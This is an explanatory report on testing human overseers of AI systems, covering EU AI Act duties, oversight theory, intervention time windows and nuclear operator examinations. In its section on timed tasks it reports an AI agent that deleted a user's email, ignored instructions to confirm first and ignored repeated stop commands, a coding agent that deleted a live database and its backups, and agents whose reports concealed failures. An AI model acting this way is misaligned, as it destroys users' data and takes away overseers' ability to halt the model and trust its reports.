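# Competency Validation for Human Overseers of AI Systems and the 100% Pass Requirement

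## What an overseer must be able to do, and which rules require it

Competency validation is a practical test that a person must pass before overseeing an AI system independently. The overseer is the person an organisation assigns to watch an AI system in use and to correct or halt it when needed. Oversight is independent when no qualified colleague is supervising to catch what the overseer misses. To pass the test, the candidate must notice that the system has gone wrong and then take an action that works. An attendance certificate or a knowledge quiz doesn't show whether someone can do this.

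The strictest form of competency validation is the perfect-score requirement, also called the 100% bar, under which a candidate who fails any of the specified test items is not authorised. Whether that bar makes sense depends on the items, which in turn depend on what the organisation wants the overseer to do.

AI systems increasingly do work that specialists used to do, and the specialists check it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* with four groups of people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, they said they needed, among other things, a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities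 and tasks. The sample was small and the study was about interface design, but the result suggests that "check the AI" doesn't define an overseer's job clearly enough to base a test on it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. The definition covers real-time oversight, in which someone halts the system or corrects a single output before harm occurs, and slower work such as retraining a model whose performance has drifted. A practical test of one person suits real-time oversight, but a developer who retrains a model over several weeks needs other skills, and colleagues can usually check the result before it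 is used.

Another reason to test overseers is doubt about whether people are good at supervising AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) summarises the criticism that people may be bad at it, both letting wrong outputs through and overruling correct ones. Green, who analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, wants evidence that humans can oversee AI systems before anyone enforces oversight as a safeguard. Competency validation tests individual candidates, but their combined results can also provide evidence about people in general. If a dozen well-trained candidates all fail to halt a system in time, the problem is probably the task, which more training won't fix.

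### Override, intervene and stop

Overriding means disregarding, replacing or reversing a particular output of the system. Intervening means changing or restricting what the system does while it keeps running. Stopping means halting the system and leaving it in a safe state, where neither the system nor whatever it was controlling causes further harm.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) to issue customer refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether a refund is due, and adds each approved refund to a queue that is paid out at intervals. One employee oversees the agent from a screen.

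Suppose the agent approves a refund for a coat that the customer never sent back. The overseer uses an override to reverse that one refund, and the agent carries on with the next request. If ten refunds then appear within a few minutes for goods that never reached the warehouse, reversing them one at a time would be too slow. The overseer instead uses an intervention to block every refund without a warehouse receipt, while the agent continues to handle the rest.

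Finally, suppose the agent starts refunding orders that nobody has complained about. The overseer cannot tell which class of refund will go wrong next, so blocking particular classes is not enough, and the overseer has to halt the agent. Payments the agent has already approved will still leave the bank unless somebody holds them, and some of those are valid refunds that customers are waiting for. To reach a safe state, the overseer must therefore also establish which payments have gone out, which are on hold, and who will deal with the held ones.

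Choosing among the three actions is part of the skill. The harm continues if the action is too weak, but an overly strong action causes harm of its own. For example, halting the agent over a single doubtful refund leaves every other customer waiting. Sterz and colleagues make a similar point about a factory, where a stop button is available, but pressing it for no reason would idle the production line.

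Researchers define these terms differently. For Gaube and colleagues, "intervention" covers everything from correcting one output to redesigning the system. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would call all three of the refund overseer's actions "control", because they happen while the system runs and aim to prevent a failure. They keep "oversight" mainly for governance and review after the fact. They complain that regulators use the two words interchangeably, which lets an organisation satisfy a demand for oversight by reading logs the following week. A test that names the actions an overseer must take avoids this ambiguity.

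### Four conditions of effective oversight

An overseer's knowledge is of little use without the power to affect the system. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be chiefly to mitigate risk, and they argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button malfunctions or the workplace ignores their decisions by default. The amount of power needed varies by system. A robot that assists a factory worker might need a stop button or manual controls, while for a tool that recommends university applicants, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

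Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which actions are available and what each would lead to. The refund overseer has to see whether the warehouse has logged a return, but does not have to understand the agent's inner workings. A screen that shows only the agent's decision and the amount would leave out the return status.

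Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Sleep deprivation or intoxication can take this ability away, as can monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles if the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Sterz and colleagues count even a reflexive press of the stop button, milliseconds before a robot injures someone, as a self-controlled decision.

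An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to mitigate the risks and give suitable weight to the interests of users and others. Divided loyalty is probably a more common failure than malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must keep a hiring system fair and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict when the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. A refund overseer whose bonus depends on clearing the queue quickly would face a similar conflict.

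On their account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Their formula is therefore that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So if an organisation certifies an overseer and then gives them a control that does not work, the certificate makes them look responsible for harm they had no power to prevent. Gaube and colleagues regard this illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm, as the most critical failure of oversight.

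Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the four conditions because it already contributes to them. Being competent at a task means, roughly, knowing what to do and being able to do it. A competent overseer is therefore more likely to gain and keep epistemic access, stay in control of their own actions and use their causal power well. Sterz and colleagues doubt that anyone could be effective without competence, so it is close to necessary, but it is not sufficient.

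### Which of the four a test can observe

An examiner can use Sterz and colleagues' definitions to distinguish fairly clearly between what they can observe and what they must take on trust, although Sterz and colleagues were not writing about examinations.

Epistemic access is the easiest to examine. The examiner can place a bad refund among good ones, watch whether the candidate spots it, and ask for the reason. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the right information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. An examiner can test detection and interpretation directly, but can test availability only if the candidate works with the same screen, data and delays as on the job. A candidate who excels on a clean training display may be relying on information that the live system doesn't supply.

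An examiner can test only part of an overseer's causal power. A test that uses the real controls, or a faithful copy, will show whether the candidate can operate them and may reveal that a control doesn't work, but it won't show whether the candidate has the authority to use them. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that operators have the authority to decide among the flawed assumptions about oversight. Its example is the algorithm that Ofqual, the exams regulator, used in 2020 to standardise British school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm worked in practice, so the grades would have been the same even if every member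 had passed a demanding test on the algorithm.

Overseers may also have formal authority and not use it. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer who must file a report after every override, and has no good explanation ready, may let a bad output stand. An examination doesn't include this reporting requirement unless the examiner adds it.

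A test can show self-control only on the day it is taken. A candidate who is alert at ten in the morning gives little evidence of how they will perform months later, at the end of a night shift, after thousands of correct refunds. Intentions are the hardest to test, because a candidate who wants the job and knows that someone is watching will behave as a conscientious overseer would. A test may identify someone who makes no effort even then, but it will not show how a bonus scheme would affect an overseer's intentions on the job.

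A pass provides evidence about an overseer's skill, some of it strong, but little evidence about anything else. An organisation has to inspect its own arrangements to find out whether its overseers have authority, tolerable shifts and no conflict of interest, because a stricter exam or a higher pass mark would not reveal this.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, nearly lists the three actions by name. It divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several dates and rewrote one provision that is directly relevant to testing staff.

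Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems. Its fourth paragraph requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Points (a) to (c) are understanding the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, staying aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking), and interpreting outputs correctly. Point (d) covers overrides, which include deciding not to use the system at all as well as deciding to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or interrupting it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Omnibus did not change points (d) and (e). Their wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which follows the consolidated law as at 27 July 2026, is identical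 to the wording that Sterz and colleagues quoted from the 2024 text.

The duty in this paragraph falls on the provider and concerns the system, so a provider can comply without anyone testing an overseer. Point (e) joins intervening and interrupting with "or", which suggests that a system with a good stop function and no finer control might satisfy it. If so, a test that requires all three actions would be stricter than the law. Because of proportionality, even these abilities may vary from one system to another.

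Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven because its items range from the concrete, such as a stop button, to the abstract, such as understanding the system's limits. They also point out that it omits the system's inputs. That would be a serious gap for the refund agent, which reads free text written by people who want money. An overseer who can interpret every decision the agent makes, but has never considered where its inputs come from, will be slow to recognise fraud.

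Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support. According to Sterz and colleagues, this idea appeared only in a recital, part of the non-binding preamble, in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, and later versions moved it into the law itself. It is the strongest legal basis for competency validation, because a deployer must have some reason to believe that the overseer it assigns is competent. But the paragraph, as Sterz and colleagues summarise it, does not define competence or prescribe a way to establish it. Article 14(5), which requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications, also uses the words "competence, training and authority" without defining them. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) complains that "Nobody says how exactly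 to do that or enforce it."

Neither article applies yet. According to the European Commission, the rules for high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, take effect on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same dates for the deployer's duties. Even then, the refund agent would probably fall outside both articles, so the retailer would be testing its overseer out of prudence. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit and policing, but not ordinary customer refunds.

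Article 4, on AI literacy, does apply to the retailer, since it covers providers and deployers of AI systems of every kind. It has applied since 2 February 2025, the date ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives for its chapter. The original version required organisations to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, advised that this wording did not oblige organisations to measure what employees know, although "sufficient" could be read as setting a minimum standard, which would be a reason to test them.

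The Omnibus then largely settled what Article 4 requires. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that organisations must now take measures "to support the development" of literacy. A new sentence frees them from having to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", which is nearly the opposite of requiring a pass mark. However, Article 26(2) still requires the particular overseer to be competent, so a deployer of a high-risk system cannot use the softer Article 4 to excuse an incompetent one.

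Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also says in *AI literacy* that Article 4 requires neither standardised training nor certification. It still recommends recording the type, content and duration of each AI literacy measure and who took part, because a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of a duty of care, particularly where harm results. A retailer that could show not only these attendance records but also how its overseer handled a runaway agent in a test would presumably be better placed after an accident, though no rule requires it to collect that evidence.

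### United States guidance

The nearest American equivalent, memorandum M-25-21, binds only federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch, issued it in April 2025. It concerns "high-impact" AI, broadly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies that use such systems must ensure that their operators are adequately trained and assessed. The agencies must also provide human oversight and intervention suited to the use, with a fail-safe that limits significant harm.

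The memorandum goes beyond the AI Act in one respect, because it calls for operators to be assessed as well as trained. It stops short of competency validation because each agency decides what counts as an assessment. Either a supervisor's sign-off after a briefing or a full simulation might qualify.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, is voluntary. Its item MAP 3.4 calls on organisations to define, assess and document processes for operator and practitioner proficiency, including relevant technical standards and certifications. This is the most direct reference to operator proficiency in any of these texts. But because the item concerns the process, an organisation could follow it with a well-documented test that every candidate passes, and never learn that the test was too easy.

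### Standards on human oversight

Technical standards usually supply the detail that legislation omits. In May 2023 the European Commission mandated the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the high-risk requirements, and it amended the mandate in June 2025. If providers follow the harmonised standards, their systems will be presumed to conform to the Act. In 2025 CEN and CENELEC's joint committee was drafting prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, while the international bodies ISO and IEC were drafting ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight of AI systems.

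Manheim and Homewood find this division of labour worrying because legislators have asserted that human oversight works without defining it, and have left the standards bodies to find a definition that makes the assertion true. Sterz and colleagues argue that a standard creates only a presumption, so in a dispute the courts would still have to decide whether the oversight of a particular system was effective, and a provider that had fully followed the standard could lose.

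ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, already covers staff competence. It requires the organisation to determine what competence its people need, make sure they have it on the basis of education, training or experience, and keep evidence. The organisation chooses the level, and experience alone can count. An auditor would therefore look for a file on the refund overseer, but it need not contain a practical test.

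No provision in force sets a practical test or a pass mark for overseers, and neither does MAP 3.4 or ISO/IEC 42001. A company that requires a score of 100% does so on its own authority and has to justify the figure itself, since it cannot cite the AI Act. The theory of oversight gives no number either. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so an effective overseer is one who is effective enough for the context. They describe how much is enough as an open and important question and do not answer it.

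## Override, intervene and stop as timed tasks

A company that writes its own test has to decide what the candidate must do and how quickly. Overriding, intervening and stopping each involve six steps. The overseer must detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, act (which may take only one press of a button), confirm that the action worked, and bring the system, or the affected part of its work, to a safe state. Each step takes time, and the harm can grow until the last one is complete.

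### The six steps and how they fail

At every step the overseer depends on the interface and the employer as well as on their own skill. For the refund agent, the steps need the following:

| Step | From the overseer | From the interface | From the organisation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Attention, and a sense of what normal refunds look like | A clear sign of trouble that appears early | A workload that leaves time to look | The sign appears on a screen nobody is watching |
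| Diagnose | Knowledge of how the agent goes wrong | The order and warehouse records behind each refund | Access to those records | The overseer can't tell which refunds are affected |
| Decide | Judgment about which action fits | The available actions and what each would affect | Authority, and a rule for doubtful cases | The overseer waits for a manager's permission |
| Act | Practice with the controls | A control that works from where the overseer is | Login rights and working equipment | The overseer has no access to the control |
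| Confirm the effect | The habit of checking | A live count of refunds still going out | A second way to halt the agent | The overseer assumes that the command worked |
| Reach a safe state | Knowledge of what a halt leaves unfinished | A list of payments sent, held and pending | Staff to deal with the held payments | The stop leaves work half done |

An overseer can use up nearly all the available time before noticing the need to intervene. In March 2018 an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) quotes the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking to soften a collision and relied on the operator to take over. She was looking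 down towards her phone, looked up about 1 second before impact, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB found that her licensing, experience and knowledge of the driving system played no part in the crash, so a test of how to take over the car probably wouldn't have prevented it.

Diagnosis is hardest when the system hands over control. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, a set of slides from George Mason University, distinguish this from an operator taking over after seeing the automation do something inappropriate. Their example of a handover is Air France flight 447, on which some airspeed sensors froze intermittently in a storm at night, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received a stream of error messages that didn't identify the problem. Overseers of AI agents can face a similar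 problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it can be practically impossible to find out why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan, and they cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

The employer may be the cause of a slow decision. If the retailer requires its overseer to phone a manager before halting the agent, the time the manager takes to answer adds to the response time. An overseer who has practised the halt until it takes ten seconds will still be delayed by two minutes if the manager takes that long to answer.

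The acting step failed in a case from February 2026. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* identifies Summer Yue as director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence. She had told OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to confirm with her before acting, but it started deleting her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes a screenshot in which she asks the agent what it is doing while the deletion commands continue. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, with no effect. She ran to the computer that hosted the agent. In a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that she couldn't stop the agent until she had killed all the processes on that machine.

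The account rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots. If it is accurate, she noticed the problem, decided correctly and knew how to halt the agent, but she had no working stop control where she was. A typed "stop" is a request that works only if the agent reads it and complies. Yue had earlier tried the agent on a small inbox, where it performed well. A practical test at the host computer would have had a similar gap, because it would have shown that she could stop the agent there but not that she couldn't do so from her phone.

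Yue could at least see that the deletions were continuing. Operating procedures often don't remind people to check. Bashatah and Sherry (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Standard Operating Procedures Across Safety-Critical Domains*, examined 517 steps from 29 procedures for airliners, a proposed airlock cabin for astronauts and the Tesla Model 3. Some steps require the operator to wait for something to happen, and 25% of those steps in the car procedures and 58% in the airlock procedures didn't tell the operator to check that it had happened. The paper gives 70% for airliners but elsewhere reports that more than 70% of the airliner steps do include a check, so the airliner figure is unreliable.

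The last step is easy to forget because the agent has already halted. If the refund agent records each order as refunded before sending the payment, a halt between the two leaves a customer unpaid while the record shows a refund. If it sends the payment first, a halt can leave the payment unrecorded, and a colleague may refund the customer again. The overseer has to identify such cases before anyone resumes work on the queue, and can do so only if the interface lists them.

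### Fitting the response into the window

The available time window starts at the first sign of the problem and ends when the harm occurs. Response time is how long it takes to detect the problem, decide and act, plus the time the machine takes to respond. Sherry and Bashatah recommend that designers show, for each hazard, that the response time plus a margin fits inside the window.

Suppose the retailer has started paying refunds the moment the agent approves them, so nobody can call one back. The agent malfunctions and approves 40 unjustified refunds a minute at €50 each. If the retailer is willing to lose €10,000 at most, the window is

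10,000 ÷ (40 × 50) = 5 minutes.

The overseer takes 3 minutes to detect the problem, 1 minute to diagnose it and decide, and half a minute to act. The agent takes another quarter of a minute to halt. The response time is therefore

3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 4.75 minutes.

The agent halts with 15 seconds to spare, after the retailer has lost €9,500. The overseer has only those 15 seconds to confirm that the agent has stopped. If the overseer takes all 15 to discover that the first attempt failed, a second attempt takes another 45 seconds and the loss reaches €11,500.

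The calculation unrealistically assumes that each step takes the same time every time. Suppose instead that detection takes anywhere from 2 to 4 minutes, with every value equally likely, and the other steps don't vary. The average response is still 4.75 minutes, but the overseer is too late whenever detection takes longer than 3 minutes 15 seconds, which happens 37.5% of the time. An organisation that compared only the average with the window would approve this arrangement.

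Sherry and Bashatah measure this risk with the probability of failure to complete, which is the share of trials finished too late. They propose that a rate under 0.1% is acceptable. They don't explain in the slides why they chose that figure, and directly verifying a rate that low would take thousands of trials. The retailer can still use the measure to decide what to change. If it capped the agent at 34 refunds a minute, the window would grow to about 5 minutes 53 seconds, long enough for even the slowest response, at 5 minutes 45 seconds.

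The window for an override can also vary. Suppose the retailer goes back to holding approved refunds in a queue and pays them out every 15 minutes. An overseer who needs 2 minutes to check and override a doubtful refund will be too late for any that enter the queue in the last 2 minutes before a payout. If refunds arrive evenly, that is about 13% of them, so even an overseer who never makes a mistake would fail at that rate. Instant payment leaves no time to override a single refund, but an intervention that blocks a whole class of refunds would still prevent later losses.

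The response times used in these calculations should come from people who aren't expecting a fault. Under US guidance for certifying airliners, test pilots delay their response to a malfunction by 1 second for detection and 3 seconds for reaction. Sherry and Bashatah trace the 3 seconds to a document from 1968, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. They add that a test pilot knows exactly which malfunction is coming, while a pilot on a routine flight expects none. For the same reason, a retailer that timed its overseers in an announced drill would probably get times that are too short.

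### Accidents that left no time

Sherry and Bashatah applied their method to 48 accidents involving vehicles with some automation, using US government crash investigations, and had usable data for 35. Of the 14 rear-end collisions, 10 had usable data. In 7 of those, the driver could not have avoided the crash once the hazard appeared, because stopping in time would have required braking at more than 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity. In the other 3, the driver responded inadequately and could have prevented the collision by braking harder.

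The sample is too small to show that 70% of such crashes are beyond human control. It also contains only accidents, so it leaves out every occasion on which a driver intervened successfully. Sherry and Bashatah excluded some cases because the driver never acted, and those may be the clearest failures of oversight. If all 4 excluded rear-end collisions were the driver's fault, the share of crashes in which intervention was infeasible would fall from 7 in 10 to 7 in 14. Some of the 7 drivers might also have avoided the crash by slowing down before the hazard appeared.

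The slides describe the accident analysis as work in progress. Bashatah and Sherry's 2025 paper sets out their method in a peer-reviewed journal but doesn't include the accidents, so the 7-in-10 result has not had the same scrutiny. The result still shows that infeasible interventions occur, which is reason enough to check the intervention window before testing a driver.

In their 2025 paper, Bashatah and Sherry simulated people carrying out the procedures. They assigned each part of a step a range of possible durations, based on how clear the cue was and how often people use the procedure. They drew durations at random 10,000 times for each procedure and counted how often the total exceeded the window. The simulated operators finished too late in 5.72% of airline runs and in 31% to 45% of airlock runs. For the car, the rate ranged from 2.69% to 63.47%, depending on the procedure.

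None of these results comes near 0.1%. Even the airline figure is 57 times that rate, which suggests that the simulation overstates how often trained crews fail. The durations came from general research on human performance, and the paper advises using the results only for comparison. The most useful comparison for test designers is among the car procedures, where those with unambiguous cues had much lower failure rates than those with ambiguous ones, such as a chime that can mean several things. A company could therefore reduce late responses by replacing a vague alarm, without changing how it selects or trains its overseers. *A Method for Formal Analysis and Simulation of Standard Operating Procedures* (Bashatah, 2024) notes that authorities certify machines and license operators but only loosely regulate the procedures that connect them.

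Certifying overseers doesn't give them more time to intervene. Training may help them detect, decide and act faster, but it can't make the car brake harder or the refund agent halt sooner. If the time available is too short and the examiner reproduces it, every candidate will fail. If the examiner slows the scenario down until people can pass, the examination tests a job that the overseer won't be doing. The criteria that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses to judge whether an operator action is feasible include sufficient time, enough staff, available cues, and procedures and training. An organisation can check with a stopwatch whether there is sufficient time before it spends anything on an examination.

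The time available to intervene also depends on operating conditions that a certificate seldom mentions. The NTSB investigated two crashes in which Fords using a hands-free driving feature hit stationary vehicles at night. It concluded that both situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle. One of the Fords was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. At 45 mph, the systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact. A driver who could take over safely at that speed might not be able to at 72 mph.

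### Faster agents and more of them

An AI agent can do damage before its overseer detects a problem. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that, according to his account, a single command did the damage and a 30-hour outage followed. Someone watching the screen would have had nine seconds at most to detect, diagnose, decide and act. They may have had no time at all, since the first visible sign was probably the command itself.

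The startup's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he pointed out that the hosting provider's system required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. Without a skilled overseer, a confirmation step would still have given a person time to refuse, and a separate backup would have limited the harm even if nobody had noticed.

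Adding agents can slow detection or shorten the window. Suppose the retailer runs five refund agents under one overseer. If only one malfunctions, the window is still 5 minutes, but the overseer has five streams to watch and will probably take longer to notice. If all five share a faulty update, they approve 200 bad refunds a minute and reach the €10,000 limit after 1 minute. An alarm that cut detection from 3 minutes to 30 seconds would bring the response time down to 2.25 minutes, which is still more than twice the window. If ten agents shared the update, the window would be 30 seconds. Pressing the button and waiting for the halt takes 45 seconds, so the overseer would be too late even if they detected the problem and decided what to do instantly.

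Mitchell and colleagues argue that people already have trouble keeping up with agents, which produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. One error can also affect the steps that follow. When several agents work together, a failure may arise because one didn't pass on information that another needed, and an overseer who watches each agent separately might miss it. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure how much time overseers have in particular jobs.

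Making the agent wait for approval before each important action gives the overseer more time to intervene, because the harm can't occur until somebody agrees. But Mitchell and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The retailer might do better to require approval only for unusual refunds and hold all the others for 30 minutes before paying. That delay would apply however many agents had failed. The agents could also halt automatically when refund approvals rise above a set rate, leaving the overseer to find the cause and separate the valid refunds from the bad ones. These changes alter the overseer's job, so the retailer should make them before it designs the test.

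### Running the work after a stop

Stopping an AI system leaves its work undone. With the refund agent, this mostly means customers wait longer, but a hospital or chemical plant has to keep operating, and people may have to take over within minutes. An overseer who is excellent at stopping the system may not know how to do its work. Gaube and colleagues treat the handover from AI to people as a separate form of oversight from catching errors, and say that it requires enough awareness of the situation to transfer control safely.

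The proposed measure for this skill is the time to safe manual control. It runs from when somebody switches the AI off until people are demonstrably running the work within set limits without it. For one unit of a chemical plant, the target might be stable operation within 30 minutes. Staff are timed in a drill in which they work without the AI or any dashboards and alarm filters that depend on it. No regulation or standard discussed so far requires this measure.

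The measure mostly concerns the organisation, because an overseer often can't do the work alone. Suppose the retailer receives 60 refund requests an hour and a trained employee can decide 10. It needs six people to keep up. If only the overseer and one colleague are available, the backlog grows by 40 requests an hour and reaches 320 by the end of an eight-hour shift. A drill with the staff actually on duty would reveal the shortage within the first hour, but no individual test would.

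Time to safe manual control may also increase over the years. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more work a system does, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, which leaves the operator least prepared when intervention matters most. Employees who decided refunds by hand before the agent arrived may be slow at it two years later, and newer colleagues may never have done it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that employers rotate staff to protect their attention and take deliberate steps to preserve their knowledge of the work.

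A weak fallback could also delay the stop. An overseer who knows that halting the agent will leave hundreds of customers waiting, with nobody trained to help them, has a reason to watch for another minute before stopping it. In the refund example, that minute would cost the retailer another €2,000 and take the loss past its limit, because the response has only 15 seconds to spare.

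## How practical examinations of operators are built and run

Once a company has checked that an overseer has enough time to act, it can design the test. The most detailed published model comes from nuclear power. Reactor control room operators supervise automatic systems and have to take over when one fails. The NRC licenses each operator individually, and its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021, Revision 12) sets out how examiners should write, run and grade the examination. The NRC published Revision 12 in September 2021 and has used it for examinations since March 2022.

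The two main licences are for reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior reactor operators, who direct the crew. The company that runs the plant may draft the examination, but the NRC approves it and always runs the practical part itself. The company, which needs people on shift, therefore doesn't decide who passes.

### Written questions, single tasks and simulator scenarios

The written exam for reactor operators has 75 multiple-choice questions worth one point each, and senior operators have 25 more. Exam writers choose topics by random sampling from a catalogue of knowledge and abilities, which makes it harder to favour whatever the training course covered best. Between 38 and 45 of the 75 questions must require comprehension or analysis, not just memory. Reviewers rate difficulty from 1 to 5 and reject questions at either extreme, presumably because a question that everyone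 gets right or wrong doesn't help separate candidates.

The practical part begins with job performance measures, which are single tasks that a candidate performs alone. A reactor operator candidate does 15 of them, 4 on administrative topics such as radiation control and 11 on plant systems. Each task has starting conditions, a cue to begin, and a task standard, which is the end result that counts as success. At least two steps must be critical, meaning the candidate can't reach the end result without doing them correctly. In one of the NRC's examples, the candidate opens the valves that let steam leave the reactor. A steam line then breaks, and the candidate has to close two named valves before two areas of the plant get too hot, about 8 minutes after the first alarms.

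The usual method must fail in 4 to 6 of the 11 system tasks. For example, equipment might break down partway through, and the candidate has to recognise this and find another approved way to finish. The candidate's instructions must not hint at the failure.

Candidates can't operate the equipment of a working plant during a test, so they describe what they would do. To get credit for closing a valve, for example, a candidate has to explain that they are turning the wheel clockwise and watching the stem move inward until they feel resistance. Pointing at the valve and saying it is closed isn't enough. A candidate who misses a critical step can still pass the task by correcting the mistake without making the state of the plant worse. To pass this part of the examination, a candidate must complete at least 80% of the tasks satisfactorily, or 12 of the 15.

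The simulator scenarios test how candidates handle several problems at once. Up to three candidates work as a crew in a simulated control room, usually for 60 to 90 minutes. A typical scenario has two to four abnormal events, such as a failed pump, and one or two major disturbances that set off the plant's automatic protection. The NRC favours faults that develop gradually, such as a small leak that grows, because sudden ones often leave operators little to do but watch.

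Although the crew works together, an examiner assesses each candidate individually. If a colleague corrects a candidate's mistake, the examiner grades the candidate as though nobody had corrected it. A test for independent oversight needs the same rule. Examiners note the times of key actions, keep the plant data if they need it to support a grade, and save most questions until the scenario ends.

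### Choosing the critical tasks

The most important actions in a scenario are its critical tasks. Every scenario must have at least two, and a candidate who misses more than one critical task fails the simulator test. The NRC counts a task as critical if it directly restores a safety function, if the emergency procedures require it and it is essential to dealing with the event, or if it prevents a new threat to plant safety. If a candidate needlessly puts the plant into a state that threatens two of the barriers that contain radioactive material, the examiners add a critical task after the scenario and record it as missed.

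Besides being important, a critical task needs a cue that tells the crew to act, feedback that shows whether the action is working, a way to succeed, and a measurable performance standard. Classifying the severity of an emergency doesn't qualify, because the simulator doesn't show the candidate whether the classification was right. "Understands the alarm" doesn't qualify either, because an examiner can't measure understanding objectively by watching.

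The performance standard has to include a boundary, the point at which the candidate has failed. The NRC gives the example of an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. Because the instruction sets no point at which it is too late to act, a candidate who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met the standard.

Where possible, the boundary should come from the plant itself. It might be the point where a safety function is lost or severely threatened, the point where the crew must switch to a different emergency strategy, or a time limit from the plant's safety analysis. If none of these fits, the examiner and the plant company may agree on an alternative, such as a reasonable amount of time.

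A test is fair only if the candidate can succeed. The NRC doesn't let examiners treat a task as critical if the automatic and manual controls have both failed and no action would help, because examiners would learn nothing about the candidate from the result. The same applies to an overseer with a broken stop button, so the company should repair the button before the examination.

### Keeping scenarios unpredictable

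A candidate who knows which fault is coming can pass from memory. The NRC therefore requires every scenario to be new or significantly modified, with at least two events that didn't appear in the plant's last two licensing examinations. Exam writers also vary the starting conditions, including the power level and the equipment already out of service. An early warning shouldn't always lead to the same emergency. If a small leak in a steam generator always came before a large one, candidates would prepare for the large leak as soon as they saw the small one.

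Examiners can trigger a fault when the plant reaches a certain state or the crew takes a certain action, which the NRC regards as often more valid than following a fixed timetable. Faults that come too close together can hide one another, while a long quiet period puts the crew under stress because they know something is about to happen.

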